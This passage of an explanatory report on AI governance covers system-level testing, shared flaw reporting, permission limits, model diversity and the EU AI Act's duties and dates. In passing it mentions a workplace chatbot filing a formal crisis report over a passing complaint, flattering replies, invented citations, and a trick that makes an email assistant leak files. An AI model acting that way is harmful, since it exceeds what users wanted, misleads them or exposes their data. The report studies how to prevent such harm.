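Testing a model alone can miss harm that arises from how an application's parts interact. Neumann and Singh illustrate this with an imaginary workplace chatbot for mental health. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate AI service classifies this as a crisis. The chatbot's model handles that input correctly by writing a reply suited to a person in crisis, but the system then files a formal report over a passing complaint.

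Testing the finished chatbot would reveal the unwanted report but not which part to repair. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to test models and also trace how the parts affect one another. They compare many AI systems to a blended soup, where it is hard to tell which ingredient tastes wrong and the fault may lie in the combination.

Such tests would be most useful where a deployer has to decide whether a product is fit for a particular job, but the number needed would grow quickly. An application that can use any of five models, four sets of instructions and three search tools has 60 possible combinations, and an agent that chooses its own tools may create new ones while it runs. A supplier's update can also make the results out of date. Companies that already lack staff may be able to thoroughly test only the applications that could do serious harm.

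### Sharing reports of flaws

A company that finds a flaw may be able to warn others whose products have the same one. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues for shared reporting of flaws across developers. Such reporting would suit weaknesses that recur in products without a common supplier. A trick that makes one email assistant leak files might also work on a rival's, and fixing the first assistant would not protect the second.

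Reports of problems could also lead more deployers to adopt downstream fixes, since some may not know that a fix is needed. But many developers seldom collect reports from users, so most reports might come from professional researchers. Some reports would be hard to confirm because a model's answer can change with the wording of a question. Publishing a report before a fix is ready could also help attackers, and the danger lasts longer with open-weight models because old copies remain in use.

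### Limiting what an application may do

A deployer can limit what a hidden instruction can do by restricting the application's permissions, even without understanding why the model fails. A restriction written in ordinary program code also keeps working after the supplier changes the model.

Limiting a model's permissions helps much less when the text itself causes the harm, as with a flattering reply or an invented citation. A company can still limit the consequences. For example, it can require a person to approve every rejection by a hiring tool, though this takes time.

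### Using or training less similar models

If several organisations use models that fail on different people, a person misjudged by one may get a fair decision from another. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, November 2026) examines how to achieve this with a single dataset. The goal is for classifiers that give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to offer someone a loan, to each be accurate without all failing on the same person.

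Separate data would be the simplest solution. Suppose a classifier trained on a random sample has a probability q of misjudging a particular applicant. If t classifiers learn from t separate samples of the same size, then

P(all t misjudge the applicant) = qᵗ

If each classifier has a 20% chance of misjudging an applicant and their errors are independent, five lenders using separate classifiers will all misjudge the applicant only 0.03% of the time. If the lenders shared one classifier, all five would misjudge the applicant 20% of the time. But the separate classifiers need five times as much data.

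One dataset may provide a similar benefit, depending on why the classifier fails. Training often involves random choices, and different choices may produce a classifier that judges the applicant correctly. Cohen and colleagues prove that retraining on the same data works for "replicable" methods, which nearly always produce the same classifier from different samples if the random choices stay the same. With fresh random choices each time, the chance that every classifier misjudges the applicant falls exponentially with the number of classifiers.

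Retraining cannot make up for missing data. Suppose 0.1% of applicants are well qualified but have an unusual work history. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.999^1,000), and every classifier trained on that sample may reject such applicants. A sample of about 4,600 reduces that chance to 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance that every classifier fails on the same person.

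These theorems are about classifiers, and training several large language models would cost far more than training several classifiers. Mixing existing models is cheaper, but it barely reduced shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy. An employer that chose a weaker model for variety could make more mistakes overall.

Using a variety of models also makes it harder to fix mistakes upstream. A mistake that affects ten products may need one repair if they are all built on the same model, but ten if each is built on a different one. Variety is therefore most useful against mistakes nobody has found yet.

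### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The European Union's AI Act puts some duties on companies that train models and others on those that build or use applications. *Article 3* defines a provider as an organisation or person that develops a general-purpose model or an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A downstream provider builds a model into a system. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A law firm that uses a chatbot is a deployer, but someone who uses one for their own lawsuit probably is not.

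The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of general-purpose models have particular responsibilities because other companies can build the models into many systems. The Commission's amended text of *Article 53* requires these providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give downstream providers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

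This addresses developers' complaints to Gao and colleagues about poor documentation. But Article 53 requires a provider to explain a model's limitations, not to remove them. It also exempts many open-source models from both documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk, though their providers must still follow the rules on copyright and training content. People who build on exempt models may therefore get less help from the law, even though they can inspect the parameters themselves.

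The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. It must also be able to be "propagated at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products and services that depend on it. Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, includes the spread of false or discriminatory content among these risks and links them to a model's capabilities and reach.

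The Act's definition of systemic risk nearly covers harm that recurs because products inherit it from a shared model. But the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, so the definition seems to leave out a flaw in a modest model that thousands of products use. It also fits poorly with harm that arises separately in many models. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category instead of resolving the uncertainty.

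### What applies in December 2026

The Act's duties already apply to providers of general-purpose models, but many of its rules for particular uses do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For a hiring tool, the duties are now divided as follows.

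| Role | Example | Duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The company that trains the model | Documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright policy, summary of training content | Since August 2025, with full enforcement since August 2026 |
| Downstream provider | The firm that builds a tool for ranking CVs | Requirements for high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 |
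| Deployer | The employer that uses the tool | Obligations for users of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 |

The dates for general-purpose models come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline which Parliament updated in October 2026. AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028 to comply. The delay is partly because the European standards bodies twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. The first of these standards appeared in October 2026.

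A transparency rule for certain content-generating systems already on the market before August took effect on 2 December 2026. So did a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives "nudification" apps as an example, like the one students used in Almendralejo. The ban targets the system that makes the images, so it does not rely on every user behaving well.

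Enforcement against model providers began on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Stan reports that the EU gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models, but that its evaluation unit had only 36 staff. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

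For now, the Act has more force upstream than in many settings where people make consequential decisions. Not everyone sees the delay as a loss of protection. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendments postponed them without fixing them.

### Lawsuits as a different approach

American discrimination law, by contrast, allows people to sue over a decision without waiting for rules written for AI. The applicants in Mobley v. Workday can challenge the effect of the whole system, whether that effect comes from a model, a setting or how the parts fit together. They do not have to show that a foundation model caused their rejections.

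A lawsuit can address harms that a developer failed to foresee, and the threat of being sued gives every company involved a reason to prevent them. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, can take years, and depends on job applicants discovering that an employer used AI.

The European rules create records earlier, but an applicant would not see most of them. Under Article 53, a model's provider must give technical documentation to the authorities on request and information about the model's limitations to companies that build on it. The provider has to publish only a summary of the training content.
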